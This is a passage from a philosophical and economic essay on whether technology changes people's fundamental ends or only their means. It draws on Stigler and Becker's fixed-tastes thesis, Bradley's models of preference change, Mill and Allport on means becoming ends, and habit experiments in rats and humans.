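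Dworkin's approach helps explain why young campaigners appeal to fairness when they argue with their elders, who already care about it. But it can also make values seem more continuous than they are, because people can give almost any new demand an old name. Dworkin's requirement that an interpretation fit earlier commitments limits this somewhat. Suppose a grandfather ran a coal-fired factory without knowing what its smoke would do to strangers a century later. If he would have closed it had he known, he already cared about those strangers and lacked only a fact. Otherwise, his grandchildren want something he didn't, even though they all call it justice.

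Dworkin could answer that justice required the factory's closure all along and that the grandfather misunderstood justice. That would be a claim about what is in fact valuable, and it could be true even if the grandfather never valued the strangers' welfare. Dworkin's view also doesn't support the claim about cultures. He thought that people who share the concept of equality but interpret it differently genuinely disagree about values, not about facts or dictionary definitions.

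Berlin's view doesn't imply that one value must replace another. A society may value both liberty and equality for centuries but change how much of one it will give up for the other.

### A change of priority

Berlin denied that there was any common currency for comparing values. But if we assume for the moment that there is one, we can describe how much people want security and autonomy with a single utility function:

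U = ln(security) + ln(autonomy)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and we measure both security and autonomy with positive numbers. Economists use "marginal utility" for the rate at which utility rises with a small increase in something. In this function, the marginal utility of security is 1 divided by the amount of security, and likewise for autonomy, so the more people have of either, the less another unit adds to utility.

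Suppose people in a poor society have a security of 1 and an autonomy of 4. The marginal utilities are then 1 for security and 0.25 for autonomy, so a small gain in security is worth four times as much as an equal gain in autonomy, and these people might accept a strict landlord in return for his protection. Better harvests and medicines then raise their security to 10, which lowers its marginal utility to 0.1, while the marginal utility of autonomy stays at 0.25. A small gain in autonomy is now worth two and a half times as much as an equal gain in security, and they may start to resist the landlord. Their priorities have reversed without any change in their utility function. Inglehart's view that people living under scarcity put material security first has this structure.

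If we look only at choices between certain outcomes, there is no fact about whether these people now care less about security or more about autonomy, beyond the change in the ratio of the two marginal utilities. The calculation seems to show that they care less about security, since only its marginal utility fell. But the function U = security × autonomy ranks all certain outcomes in the same order, and with it the marginal utility of security stays at 4 while that of autonomy rises from 1 to 10. With both functions, the ratio of security's marginal utility to autonomy's falls from 4 to 0.4.

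A change of ends would look different. Suppose another society comes to give autonomy five times its former weight, so that its function becomes

U = ln(security) + 5 ln(autonomy)

We can compare the two societies by asking them about the same pair of outcomes:

| Outcome | Original function | New function |
|---|---|---|
| Security 2, autonomy 4 | 2.08 | 7.62 |
| Security 1, autonomy 5 | 1.61 | 8.05 |

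Numbers can't be compared across columns, so only their order within each column matters. People with the original function prefer the first outcome, and people with the new function prefer the second. But when security is 10 and autonomy is 4, both societies would rather gain a unit of autonomy than a unit of security. An observer who saw them only in prosperity couldn't tell which society had changed its ends. If a war reduced security to 1, the society with the original function would again put security first, and the other would not.

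The strict version of the claim is that technology never changes how people rank the things they value. If this covered changes of priority like the first society's, any invention that made people much safer might refute it. The strict version is more plausible if it covers only how people rank whole outcomes.

### Dewey's objection

This way of comparing ends assumes that people's rankings stay the same while they work out how to get what they want. Dewey rejected the idea of fixed ends, in *Theory of valuation* (1939) and elsewhere. He argued that people revise their ends as they learn what means those ends require. Pragmatist accounts of technology have developed this idea.

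The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains Dewey's argument with a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log that could bridge it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a fall would seriously injure her. A hungry-looking bear is also on the other side. She decides she doesn't want to get to the lake after all. Dewey thought it would be irrational for her to treat the lake as a fixed end and ask only how to reach it, because she can't know whether an end is worth pursuing until she knows what reaching it would involve and what would follow from it.

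He was right about this, but the walker's ranking of whole outcomes may not have changed. Before she set out, she would have preferred being at the lake unhurt to being at home unhurt, and being at home unhurt to being at the lake with a broken leg. She still has these preferences, but she has learned that the first outcome is less likely than she thought. "Getting to the lake" was only part of an outcome, and she gave it up because she also wanted to avoid injury.

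Dewey accepted part of this reply. The encyclopedia quotes his admission that judgment eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear". He thought we can't deliberate without taking some of the things we care about for granted, although we may reconsider them on another occasion. He also allowed that people enjoy some things for themselves. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education*, he describes a man who enjoys talking with friends at one time and hearing a symphony at another. Each is an intrinsic value for him, and nothing else could take its place. He has to compare them, and so treat them as means to some further end, only when he must give one up to have the other.

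The encyclopedia's example of a man buying a suit is harder to classify. He usually cares more about durability and a low price than about style, but he needs this suit for job interviews. Dewey thought that the man has to decide how much style matters here, because his usual weights may not fit the new situation. If he buys the stylish suit only to impress employers, style is a means to a job and his ends are the same. But Dewey also thought that deliberating could change the man's tastes, so that he came to prize style more and a low price less. If he later pays extra for a stylish dressing gown that nobody else will see, and wouldn't have done so before on the same income, he has probably acquired a new end.

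So people can revise many of their goals while still wanting some things for their own sake. But Dewey's argument does cast doubt on the claim that technology changes only means. If thinking about means can change what people want for its own sake, a new technology could change their ends by giving them new means to think about.

### Fixing the description first

We can settle on a description of a value before we look at the case, so that we don't choose whichever description gives the answer we want. For example, a historian studying whether the value of privacy survived the internet could use letters and diaries from 1900 to write down what people wanted then, before reading what their descendants say about social media.

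The next step is to ask whether people's ranking of fully described outcomes has changed. A full description includes everything they care about, such as how a result came about and who chose it. It should also use neutral terms, because two people can both rank "a dignified life" first while imagining quite different lives. Both people must also consider the same outcomes, with the same consequences, or a difference in their factual beliefs could look like a difference in their ends.

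The historian might describe three outcomes for the woman with tuberculosis and her great-granddaughter. In the first, only her family knows that she is ill. In the second, she chooses to tell thousands of strangers. In the third, a neighbour tells those strangers without her permission. In all three, she receives the same care and nobody thinks less of her or her family.

Both women might put the third outcome last, which would suggest that they both value deciding who knows about their lives as an end. They might still rank the other two differently. If the older woman would be just as happy with the second outcome as with the first, she kept her illness secret because of what she thought would happen if people knew. If she would still prefer the first, she also valued reticence for its own sake, and her great-granddaughter may not. They would then share one end and differ in another, although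 both might call what they want "privacy".

The historian can't ask the older woman, who may never have imagined telling thousands of strangers anything. If she therefore had no preference between the first two outcomes, her great-granddaughter has formed a new preference rather than reversed an old one. But a diary might show that the older woman did have a preference. For example, she might have written that a cousin who published a memoir of his illness should have kept it to himself, even though he received nothing but sympathy.

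## Explaining changed behaviour without changed ends

A historian can sometimes learn from a diary what a woman in 1900 wanted, but economists usually have only records of what people bought and how they spent their time. Both can change greatly within a generation. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed explaining such changes without assuming any change in tastes.

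"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" means "there is no disputing about tastes". In their paper of that name, Stigler and Becker compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually quote the phrase to mean that tastes are personal and beyond argument. Stigler and Becker thought that when two generations or two countries behave differently, an economist should keep looking for differences in prices or incomes. If they are right, technology changes only means, and cultures differ only in their circumstances and beliefs.

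### What households produce

The proposal would be hopeless if it concerned tastes for things in shops, since nobody in 1900 wanted a phone battery. In Stigler and Becker's model, households don't want market goods as such. They combine goods with their own time and skill to produce what they do want, which the model calls "commodities", such as the enjoyment of music. A household tries to maximise

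U(Z1, ..., Zm)

where each Z is the amount of one commodity. It produces each commodity according to

Zi = fi(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

The utility function U represents the household's ends, and each f describes what the household can make from what it has. An invention can change an f, and so change almost everything the household buys and does, without changing U.

The enjoyment of a symphony has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is the full cost, in money, time and skill, of producing a little more of it. Beliefs also affect shadow prices. Stigler and Becker count knowledge as an input, "whether real or fancied", so an advertisement that convinces people a cream will make them look younger lowers the shadow price of youthful looks as they see it. They may buy more cream even though their desire to look young hasn't changed.

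### Letters and calls

Suppose that a woman in 1900 has 600 minutes of free time a week, which she divides between writing to distant relatives and other leisure. Her utility function is

U = ln(contacts with distant kin) + ln(minutes of other leisure)

A letter takes her 60 minutes. If she makes c contacts, one more adds 1/c to her utility, so another minute of writing adds 1/(60c). If she has l minutes of other leisure, another minute of it adds 1/l. Her utility is highest when these two gains are equal, which happens when l = 60c, so she spends as long on letters as on other leisure. She therefore writes for 300 minutes and makes 5 contacts.

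Her great-granddaughter has the same utility function and free time, but reaches a relative with a five-minute call. By the same reasoning, she spends 300 minutes on calls, so she makes 60. The shadow price of a contact has fallen from 60 minutes to 5.

The two women have the same utility function, and each gives half of her free time to her relatives. The younger woman contacts her family twelve times as often, but this doesn't show that she cares about them twelve times as much. A large change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a change in ends, unless we know how much time, effort or money the behaviour used to take.

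### Music and heroin

The phone lowered the great-granddaughter's shadow price of contact, but people can also change their own shadow prices. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want, and he treated this as a change of taste. Stigler and Becker argue instead that practice makes people better at listening. An experienced listener gets more enjoyment from an hour at a concert than a beginner does, so the experienced listener faces a lower shadow price for enjoyment and consumes more of it.

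Listening today also builds skill for later, which lowers today's price further. In the model, the shadow price of music appreciation is

(value of an hour) / (appreciation from one more hour) − (value of the time it will save later)

For example, if a beginner's hour is worth $20 and yields 2 units of appreciation, and each unit saves $3 of listening time later, then a unit costs $10 − $3 = $7. Years later, an hour might yield 4 units. With fewer years left to benefit, the saving might be only $1 a unit, and the price would be $5 − $1 = $4.

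Whether listeners also spend more hours on music depends on their elasticity of demand for appreciation, which measures how strongly the amount they want responds to its price. If we ignore the later saving and assume that practice doubles the appreciation they get from an hour, the price of appreciation halves. With an elasticity of 2, they want four times as much appreciation and spend twice as many hours listening. With an elasticity of 1, as in the letters example, they want twice as much and their hours don't change.

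Stigler and Becker suppose that heroin works the other way round. Users want euphoria, but each use reduces their capacity to produce it later. If a dose comes to yield a quarter of the euphoria it once did, euphoria becomes four times as expensive. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, users then consume half as much euphoria as before, and need twice as many doses to get it. Over time they take more heroin and get less pleasure from it, even though what they want hasn't changed.

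In Stigler and Becker's model, people become addicted to heroin because their demand for euphoria responds so little to the price of euphoria. This reverses the usual view that addiction is why users hardly respond to the price of heroin. Stigler and Becker also conclude that a user who correctly foresaw the consequences and took heroin anyway would be worse off if someone prevented it.

The account fits rising doses, but Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, doubt that it explains everything. Heroin disrupts the nervous system. If preferences are mental states, and the brain realises the mind, it would be surprising if so large a disturbance left all of a person's basic preferences unchanged. They expect less extreme changes, such as growing up or becoming pregnant, to alter some basic preferences too.

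### Why the young adopt new things first

When a society changes permanently, young people usually change their behaviour more than old people do. Stigler and Becker explain this by the time people have left to live, rather than by the common view that novelty draws the young away from tradition. Suppose it takes 100 hours to learn to use a computer, which then saves 10 hours a year. Someone who expects to live another 40 years gains 300 hours overall by learning, while someone who expects to live another 6 loses 40 hours. They can both be right to choose differently even if their tastes are identical.

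This explanation can be tested. If good lessons cut the learning time to 5 hours, the older person would gain 55 hours and should sign up. If most older people with access to such lessons still stayed away, that would make it more likely that they wanted something different. Economists have applied similar reasoning to other subjects, including sexual norms.

### Same tastes, opposed interests

Stigler and Becker suggest that fashion, which looks like the clearest case of changing tastes, comes from a desire for social distinction, which people get by adopting early what others will soon approve of. Last year's coat no longer gives them distinction, so they buy another.

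Distinction is mostly relative, so when some people gain it, others lose it. If your neighbours dress better, you have to spend more to keep the same distinction. Stigler and Becker therefore expect people in a rich country such as the United States to pay more attention to fashion than people in a poor country such as India, even if their tastes are the same. A visitor might easily mistake this for a difference between American and Indian values.

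The example also shows that people with identical utility functions can be in conflict. Two runners who both want to win have the same taste and can't both satisfy it. Stigler and Becker argue that people's tastes are alike, and the economist John Harsanyi thought the same of their basic preferences. Even if they are right, better information wouldn't necessarily settle people's disputes, because each household in Stigler and Becker's model wants commodities for itself.

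In welfare economics, as Rosenberg explains in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, morally permissible arrangements have to reflect compromises between people's conflicting preferences. Such conflicts could arise even if everyone had the same tastes. Runners who all want the same prize still need a rule about who gets it, and somebody still has to judge whether the rule is fair.

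Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, extends the approach to virtue, which he models as a kind of human capital, "a tool rather than taste". That seems right for a shopkeeper who is honest because customers come back. But a traveller might return a lost wallet in a town she will never visit again, when nobody saw her find it. An economist could say she used her honesty to produce a clear conscience. If only honesty can produce one, though, it is hard to see how this differs from saying she values being honest.

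### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2008) examines a version of Becker's thesis that says we can explain behaviour in general by supposing that people maximise expected utility with fixed and universal tastes. Bradley compares three models of preference change, and only the first two keep people's fundamental desires fixed.

Suppose a widow in 1920 is deciding whether to get a telephone. Compared with not having one, a telephone is worth 10 to her if the line is clear and −10 if it is noisy. She thinks the chance of a clear line is 0.4, so the telephone's expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and she doesn't order it.

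In the first model, classical conditioning, people change their preferences only because they learn something. If P stands for the widow's old probabilities and Q for her new ones, then on learning that A is true she adopts

Q(B) = P(B | A)

for every proposition B. That is, her new probability for B is the one she previously gave it on the supposition that A was true. Suppose a demonstration convinces her that the line is clear. The telephone is now worth 10 and she orders it. The value she puts on each fully described outcome is the same as before, and so are the prior beliefs that she brought to the evidence.

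Experience often changes people's opinions without making them certain of anything. The widow might hear her neighbour talking on the telephone through the wall, and raise her probability of a clear line from 0.4 to 0.7. Classical conditioning has no place for this unless we can find something that she learned for certain. The second model, which takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, has a more general rule:

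Q(B) = Σ P(B | Ai) × Q(Ai)

Here the Ai are possibilities, exactly one of which is true, such as "the line is clear" and "the line is noisy". She changes their probabilities directly, and her other probabilities adjust to match. For instance, she keeps her old estimate of how often her sister would ring if the line were clear, but now gives that case more weight. The telephone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so she orders it.

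Jeffrey's rule doesn't require any particular reason for the change from 0.4 to 0.7, so it also covers changes in prior beliefs, as when someone grows more trusting of machines over the years without any new evidence about them. It can't explain a change of mind by someone whose beliefs stay the same.

Suppose that the widow has had her telephone for a year and knows that the line is clear. She gradually comes to want unbroken evenings for their own sake, and values them at 12. The telephone is now worth 10 − 12 = −2, and she has it taken out. Bradley's third model, generalised conditioning, allows for this. It keeps Jeffrey's rule for beliefs and adds one for desirability, which is how much she would like a proposition to be true. If W is her new desirability, then

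W(B) = Σ Q(Ai | B) × W(B and Ai)

In words, the new desirability of having a telephone is an average over the ways she might have one, weighted by how likely each now is, given that she has one. The desirabilities of the Ai can also change, so she can want different things even if she has learned nothing. But someone who saw only that she had no telephone couldn't tell whether she disliked the interruptions or distrusted the line, just as with the societies that avoid the food.

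Bradley also has a formal condition for when fundamental preferences stay the same, which Strohmaier and Messerli set out. For any two possible worlds, the person must prefer one to the other after the change if and only if they did so before. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, so the condition closely resembles the test of whether people still rank fully described outcomes in the same order.

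However, this condition isn't enough when people are uncertain. If the widow puts the chance of a clear line at 0.7, as she did earlier, but comes to mind a noisy line three times as much, the telephone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 to her, and she refuses it. Yet she still ranks a clear telephone first, no telephone second and a noisy one last. To say that her ends haven't changed, we would also have to know that she wants each outcome as strongly as before, relative to the others.

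Bradley is sceptical of Becker's thesis. We can often explain changed behaviour by supposing that people's beliefs changed and their tastes did not. But he argues, in a passage that Strohmaier and Messerli quote, that these explanations may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence. For example, we could say that the widow had always wanted quiet evenings and didn't know how often a telephone would ring until she had one. That might be true, but we would be assuming our conclusion if our only reason for saying it were that her tastes can't have changed.

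His third model has the opposite weakness. It can fit almost any change in what people want but doesn't predict when one will happen. Strohmaier and Messerli class it with models that take a change in some preferences as given and work out how the rest should adjust. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff finds other faults with Bradley's approach, including that it is unrealistic and neglects an important way in which preferences change.

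### What could count against fixed tastes?

Stigler and Becker admit that they can't prove their hypothesis directly, and that anyone can quickly think of behaviour that nobody has yet explained in their way. They defend the hypothesis as fruitful, because an economist who doesn't accept "tastes changed" as an explanation has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. They claim that assumptions of different tastes have never illuminated any significant behaviour, and call them "a convenient crutch".

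This is a reasonable defence of a research method. Someone who hadn't read Stigler and Becker might easily attribute fashion to fickleness and overlook the pursuit of social distinction. But the assumption that tastes are stable can help researchers find such explanations even if some changes in behaviour do come from changed tastes.

The letters example shows how little we can learn from a single invention. Suppose the great-granddaughter makes only 12 calls a week, which take an hour, and spends the other 540 minutes on other leisure. This would refute the logarithmic function, because anyone with that function spends half her time on contacts, however long each one takes. But it wouldn't refute fixed tastes, because another fixed function fits both women.

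Some fixed function would fit any number of calls above zero. Twelve contacts and 540 minutes of leisure would have taken the great-grandmother 1,260 minutes, so she never had the chance to turn that week down. The same is true of any week in which the great-granddaughter uses all her free time and makes at least one call. Their choices would contradict each other only if the great-granddaughter made no calls and spent all 600 minutes on other leisure. Her great-grandmother could have done that too, but preferred 5 contacts and 300 minutes of leisure. The great-granddaughter could have that week in only 325 minutes, so she would be choosing the 600 minutes of leisure over it.

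A second invention would provide a better test. If the ratio of contacts to leisure always changes by the same percentage when the cost of a contact changes by 1%, the five letters and the 12 calls imply that this percentage is about 0.12. The function then predicts that people who can send a message in one minute will send about 16 a week. If they send 200, the economist has to give up that function or say that a message isn't really a contact.

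Economists can nearly always give an explanation of the second kind, because they can't observe commodities such as contact, euphoria and distinction, or most of the skills used to produce them. If a man listens to more music but enjoys it no more than before, they can say his appreciation rose without his noticing. If his brother hears the same concerts and gives up music, they can say the brother learned more slowly. Stigler and Becker themselves would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

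Even if we knew people's skills perfectly, we might not know their shadow prices. The economists Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter showed in the 1970s that these prices can depend on the household's tastes as well as its technology. This happens when one activity produces two things at once. Suppose that two fathers each spend an hour worth $20 cooking dinner with their daughters. The first would pay $15 for an hour of his daughter's company, so the dinner costs him only $5. The second would pay nothing, so the dinner costs him $20. If the first father cooks more often, we can say that dinner is cheaper for him, but it is cheaper because he values his daughter's company more.

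Stigler and Becker would have to deny that the fathers' tastes differ. They might say instead that the father who cooks more is better at talking to children. If so, lessons in talking to children should make the other father cook more. If the lessons made no difference, a difference in taste would start to look like the simpler explanation.

Stigler and Becker also claim that no other approach has comparable generality and power. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that models with changing preferences are usually more general, since they include the case in which preferences stay fixed. They think the claim must be that fixed tastes explain enough and do so more simply. That is sometimes true, but "euphoric capital" and a specially inelastic demand for euphoria also complicate the explanation. Strohmaier and Messerli also report an objection by the theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List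 that explaining every change by new information would require crediting people with beliefs and preferences about far more possibilities than anyone plausibly has in mind.

Household production is much less controversial than fixed tastes. Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, reports that economists, family sociologists and demographers now widely accept it. Heckman points to its continuing use in empirical work. One can accept that the great-granddaughter produces contact from minutes and a phone, and still wonder whether she wants contact as much as her great-grandmother did.

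### Whether economic life shapes tastes

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed research from economics, anthropology, psychology and history, and concluded that the form of a society's economy appears to shape its people's tastes and values. If it does, economists can't take those tastes as given. Such preferences are "endogenous" because they arise within the system that the economist is studying.

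In *The Devil is in the Details*, an essay on a later book by Bowles, Kranton (2017) wrote that the profession had "(almost) caught up" with him. She warns that a government might introduce a payment or a fine on the assumption that people's motives will stay the same, and find that it has weakened their willingness to help each other without such incentives. The policy will then work differently than its designers expected.

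In experiments reported in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) found that people were less socially minded in more anonymous settings. Market competition also made them less so, both by encouraging opportunistic behaviour and because the market institution itself reduced how much participants cared about others. Stigler and Becker could accept the increase in opportunism, because people who haven't changed may still behave worse when being kind means giving up more. The other effect is a problem for them, because it concerns how much people care. But an experiment only shows what people do during a session, and participants might be as generous as ever afterwards.

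Attitudes to risk may also depend on how much market risk people face, as they do in the formal model in *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*. In expected utility theory, an attitude to risk is part of the shape of the utility function, so in this model two societies with different levels of market risk would have different utility functions. The model shows that an economist can let tastes vary and still say exactly what they depend on, though it is not an empirical finding. It partly answers Stigler and Becker's complaint that changes of taste can explain anything.

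A market isn't a technology, and none of this work directly shows that a machine changed anyone's ends, but it does suggest how one could. A railway that brings anonymous trade to a village might make its people care less about strangers, or lead them to enjoy risk, even if nobody comes to value the railway for its own sake.

### Whether any preferences are fundamental

The argument so far has assumed that people's changing choices rest on basic preferences, which either change or don't. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if no other preference of the person's, together with their beliefs, justifies or underlies it. Other preferences are derived. If you want the lottery ticket in someone's left hand because you have learned it is the winning one, your preference for that ticket is derived.

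Bradley doubts that there are any intrinsic preferences, the economist Ken Binmore's term for preferences that nothing a person could learn would change. People want to be rich and attractive, but not if it would make others envious enough to kill them. Bradley thinks that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs.

Strohmaier and Messerli agree that information can change almost any preference, but they distinguish information that justifies a new preference, as the news about the lottery ticket did, from information that only causes one. An outgoing man might stop enjoying company after a letter tells him that someone he loved has died. The letter would change his preference without giving him any reason to think that parties were worse than he had believed. His liking for company could therefore have been fundamental, even though a letter ended it.

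An invention that brings people new information could change their preferences in either way. A woman who sees photographs of a famine on television may begin to care about people she had never thought of. She may have learned how to serve an old end, or the photographs may have affected her as the letter affected the man.

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that fundamental preferences exist. If there were none, every preference would rest on another, and the chain would either go on forever or return to its starting point. A human mind can't store infinitely many preferences. In a loop, someone might prefer a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money, and prefer thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance, which seems to justify neither preference. They add that people often simply like one thing more than another. Someone may prefer the smell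 of old books to Chanel No. 5 because she spent happy hours reading as a child, but those hours are the cause of her preference rather than her reason for it.

The argument is most open to doubt in what it says about loops. Strohmaier and Messerli acknowledge that the philosopher Gilbert Harman took a different view of circular justification. A person's preferences might support one another, with none more basic than the rest. For example, her love of philosophy and her indifference to money could each make the other more reasonable.

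If that is how preferences work, there is no fixed set of basic ends for technology to leave unchanged. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that we could still ask whether a change in someone's whole network of attitudes began with a belief or with a desire. When the widow learned that the line was clear, her belief changed first, and her wish for a telephone followed. When she came to love quiet evenings, the change began with a desire.

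## How a means becomes an end

In Bradley's third model, the widow can start loving quiet evenings for their own sake, but the model doesn't explain how. Perhaps she first wanted quiet so that she could finish her sewing, and still wanted it after she gave up sewing. If means can become ends in this way, technology could change people's ends even if every invention at first gave them only new means.

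### Money and virtue

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that means become ends by association. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it buys. But they associate it so strongly with the things they enjoy that some come to want money itself. The pleasure of having it and the pain of lacking it are then enough to sustain the desire. Mill noticed that the wish to own money is often stronger than the wish to spend it, and can keep growing while a person's other desires fade.

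Mill's more hopeful example was virtue, which he thought people at first want only because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain. Once they associate doing right with pleasure, they may want to do right even when it brings none of its usual benefits. Mill welcomed this because he thought life would be poor if people could never come to enjoy what they had once wanted only as a means.

To find out whether a miser values money as an end, we could ask one who is dying, has no heirs and doesn't care what happens to his money afterwards whether he wants another large deposit. If he still badly wants it, he wants it for its own sake, because he knows he will never spend it. Seeing whether he still wants banknotes that the government has cancelled would be a worse test, because even a miser who loved being rich might throw them away once they no longer made him rich.

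The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), treated money as the most extreme case of a means that becomes an end, since it is useful only for exchange but people can exchange it for almost anything. His more general explanation was that when a goal takes many steps to reach, people work best if they concentrate on the next step, so they tend to lose sight of the goal. Technology could make this more common by putting more steps between people and what they want.

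However, people can stop thinking about an end without ceasing to want it. An accountant may think only about spreadsheets all week and still resign as soon as her employer stops paying her. The spreadsheets have become an end for her only if she would miss them.

### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) described a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. The sailor later became a rich banker but longed for the sea as much as ever. Allport called this "functional autonomy". He thought that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them, as a tree goes on living without its seed.

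The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practice turned means into motives, the skills people have practised most should motivate them most strongly, yet people walk and get dressed only because they want something else. Allport answered that a skill motivates people while they are still improving at it. Someone learning to drive often wants to drive for its own sake, but loses that wish once driving becomes automatic. Art, science and crafts can hold people's interest for life because nobody ever perfects them. If Allport is right, a camera is more likely than a lift button to give people a lasting new end.

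Allport's evidence is uneven. Besides the sailor, he cites rats that kept using a long path for a time after learning a shorter one, and a mollusc that kept burrowing in time with the tides for several days in a laboratory. The mollusc shows that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but not that the animal has acquired a new end. The sailor is a better example because he longs for the sea when he is away from it. If he also gave up a profitable week at the bank to go sailing, and expected nothing else from the trip, we would have good reason to think he valued sailing for its own sake.

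### Rules without their reasons

Parents often teach children a rule before the children can understand the reason for it. In Society A, where people avoid a food because it might make children ill, a three-year-old may learn only that "we don't eat that". Her parents' disapproval keeps her from eating the food, and later she may feel guilty at the thought of eating it. If she teaches the rule to her own children in the same way, the reason could be forgotten within two generations.

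She may still not value the rule as an end. She might assume her parents had a good reason, or fear what her neighbours would say. But if she learns that the new cooking method has made the food safe and still thinks eating it would be wrong, even in private, she has an end her parents didn't have.

In this way Society A could turn into Society C, whose people value obeying their ancestors for its own sake. The parents valued the rule as a means all their lives, but the daughter valued it as an end from the beginning. So a society's ends could change even if no adult's ends ever did.

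### Fitting the end to the machine

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for cases in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. For example, a school that wants its pupils to write well might buy a machine that marks multiple-choice tests. The machine can't mark essays, so the teachers set fewer of them. A few years later, the school advertises its test scores, pays bonuses for higher ones and describes its purpose as raising them. By then it is hard to go back, because people's jobs and reputations depend on the scores.

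This doesn't show that anyone at the school values high scores for their own sake. The head may want them in order to attract parents, and the teachers in order to keep their jobs. An organisation can spend decades pursuing a goal that none of its members wants as an end.

We could ask the teachers to imagine that their pupils can gain ten points by memorising patterns of answers, but will learn nothing from it, and that nobody outside the school will see the results. A teacher who still wanted the points would have acquired a new end, whereas one who saw no reason to want them would only have been working within the limits of the machine.

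Winner also thought that people come to value efficiency and speed in parts of life where these would once have seemed out of place. This is a more plausible example of a new end. If a man times his Sunday walk and is annoyed to be slower than last week, though he has nowhere to go and doesn't care about his fitness, he seems to want speed for its own sake.

### Ends that come with experience

Allport describes young mothers who don't want their children and at first look after them only because they fear the neighbours or the law, or hope for support in old age. Through caring for a child, such a mother comes to love him. Years later, the son may be a criminal who drains her savings, yet she stands by him even though none of her original motives remain.

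The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that becoming a parent can teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and can also change what they care about most. If so, they can't work out beforehand how much they will value the result. A mother may always have been capable of loving a child, as a defender of unchanging ends might say, but being able to acquire an end is different from having it. A man who would become a devoted gambler if he entered a casino doesn't value gambling if he never goes.

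People can also try to acquire an end deliberately. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses students who take a class to learn to appreciate music that doesn't yet mean much to them. Such a student already wants something, so her case is less clear than the mother's. Stigler and Becker would say that she always wanted musical enjoyment and has become better at producing it. But she may never have ranked an evening of string quartets against an evening of cards, and Strohmaier and Messerli count it as a change of preference when someone first ranks two things. If she keeps choosing quartets when she is alone and no longer cares about being a cultured person, she has a preference she didn't have before the class.

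### Rats that keep pressing

Outcome devaluation is a laboratory version of the removal test. In experiments that Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats received either brief or long training in pressing a lever for food. Adams then made the food aversive by pairing it with illness. When he gave the rats the lever again, he withheld the food so they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing would bring. The briefly trained rats pressed less than rats for which the food was still good, but the rats with long training kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

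Psychologists think that after enough repetition the sight of the lever triggers the movement directly, whatever the rat wants, so they don't conclude that the rats had come to value pressing. They call the behavior a habit, and a habit in this sense is neither a means nor an end.

Later animal studies give mixed results. Mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021) behaved like Adams's rats and pressed less for a devalued reward only if their training had been short. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after being given free access to it.

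The effect is harder to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, in a study of 31 volunteers who pressed keys for snacks, ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it, and then had another chance to press. Those with three days of training kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those with one day. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then described five attempts to induce habits by long training, all of which failed:

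| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
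| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist before the final test. People then cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74% on average, and their responses to the other signal by only 2%. Longer training did not significantly change how well they told the two signals apart. The last two experiments closely followed the procedure that had worked for Tricomi and colleagues, but without a brain scanner.

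De Wit and colleagues caution that still longer training might have produced habits, citing a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form one. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) also points out that laboratory training is short, crammed together and unlike daily life. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues tried the other standard test for habits, in which pressing starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, and couldn't detect habits that way either.

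Researchers have had more success revealing habits when they hurry people. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), volunteers had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with long training favoured the more practised set when they answered within about half a second to a second, but most of the difference disappeared when they took about two and a half to three seconds.

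This suggests a way to tell a habit from an acquired end. Someone who acts out of habit should be more likely to stop when they have time to think, but thinking shouldn't weaken an acquired end in the same way. Allport's banker, for example, might think about his longing for the sea all winter and still buy a boat in the spring.

### Other reasons to persist

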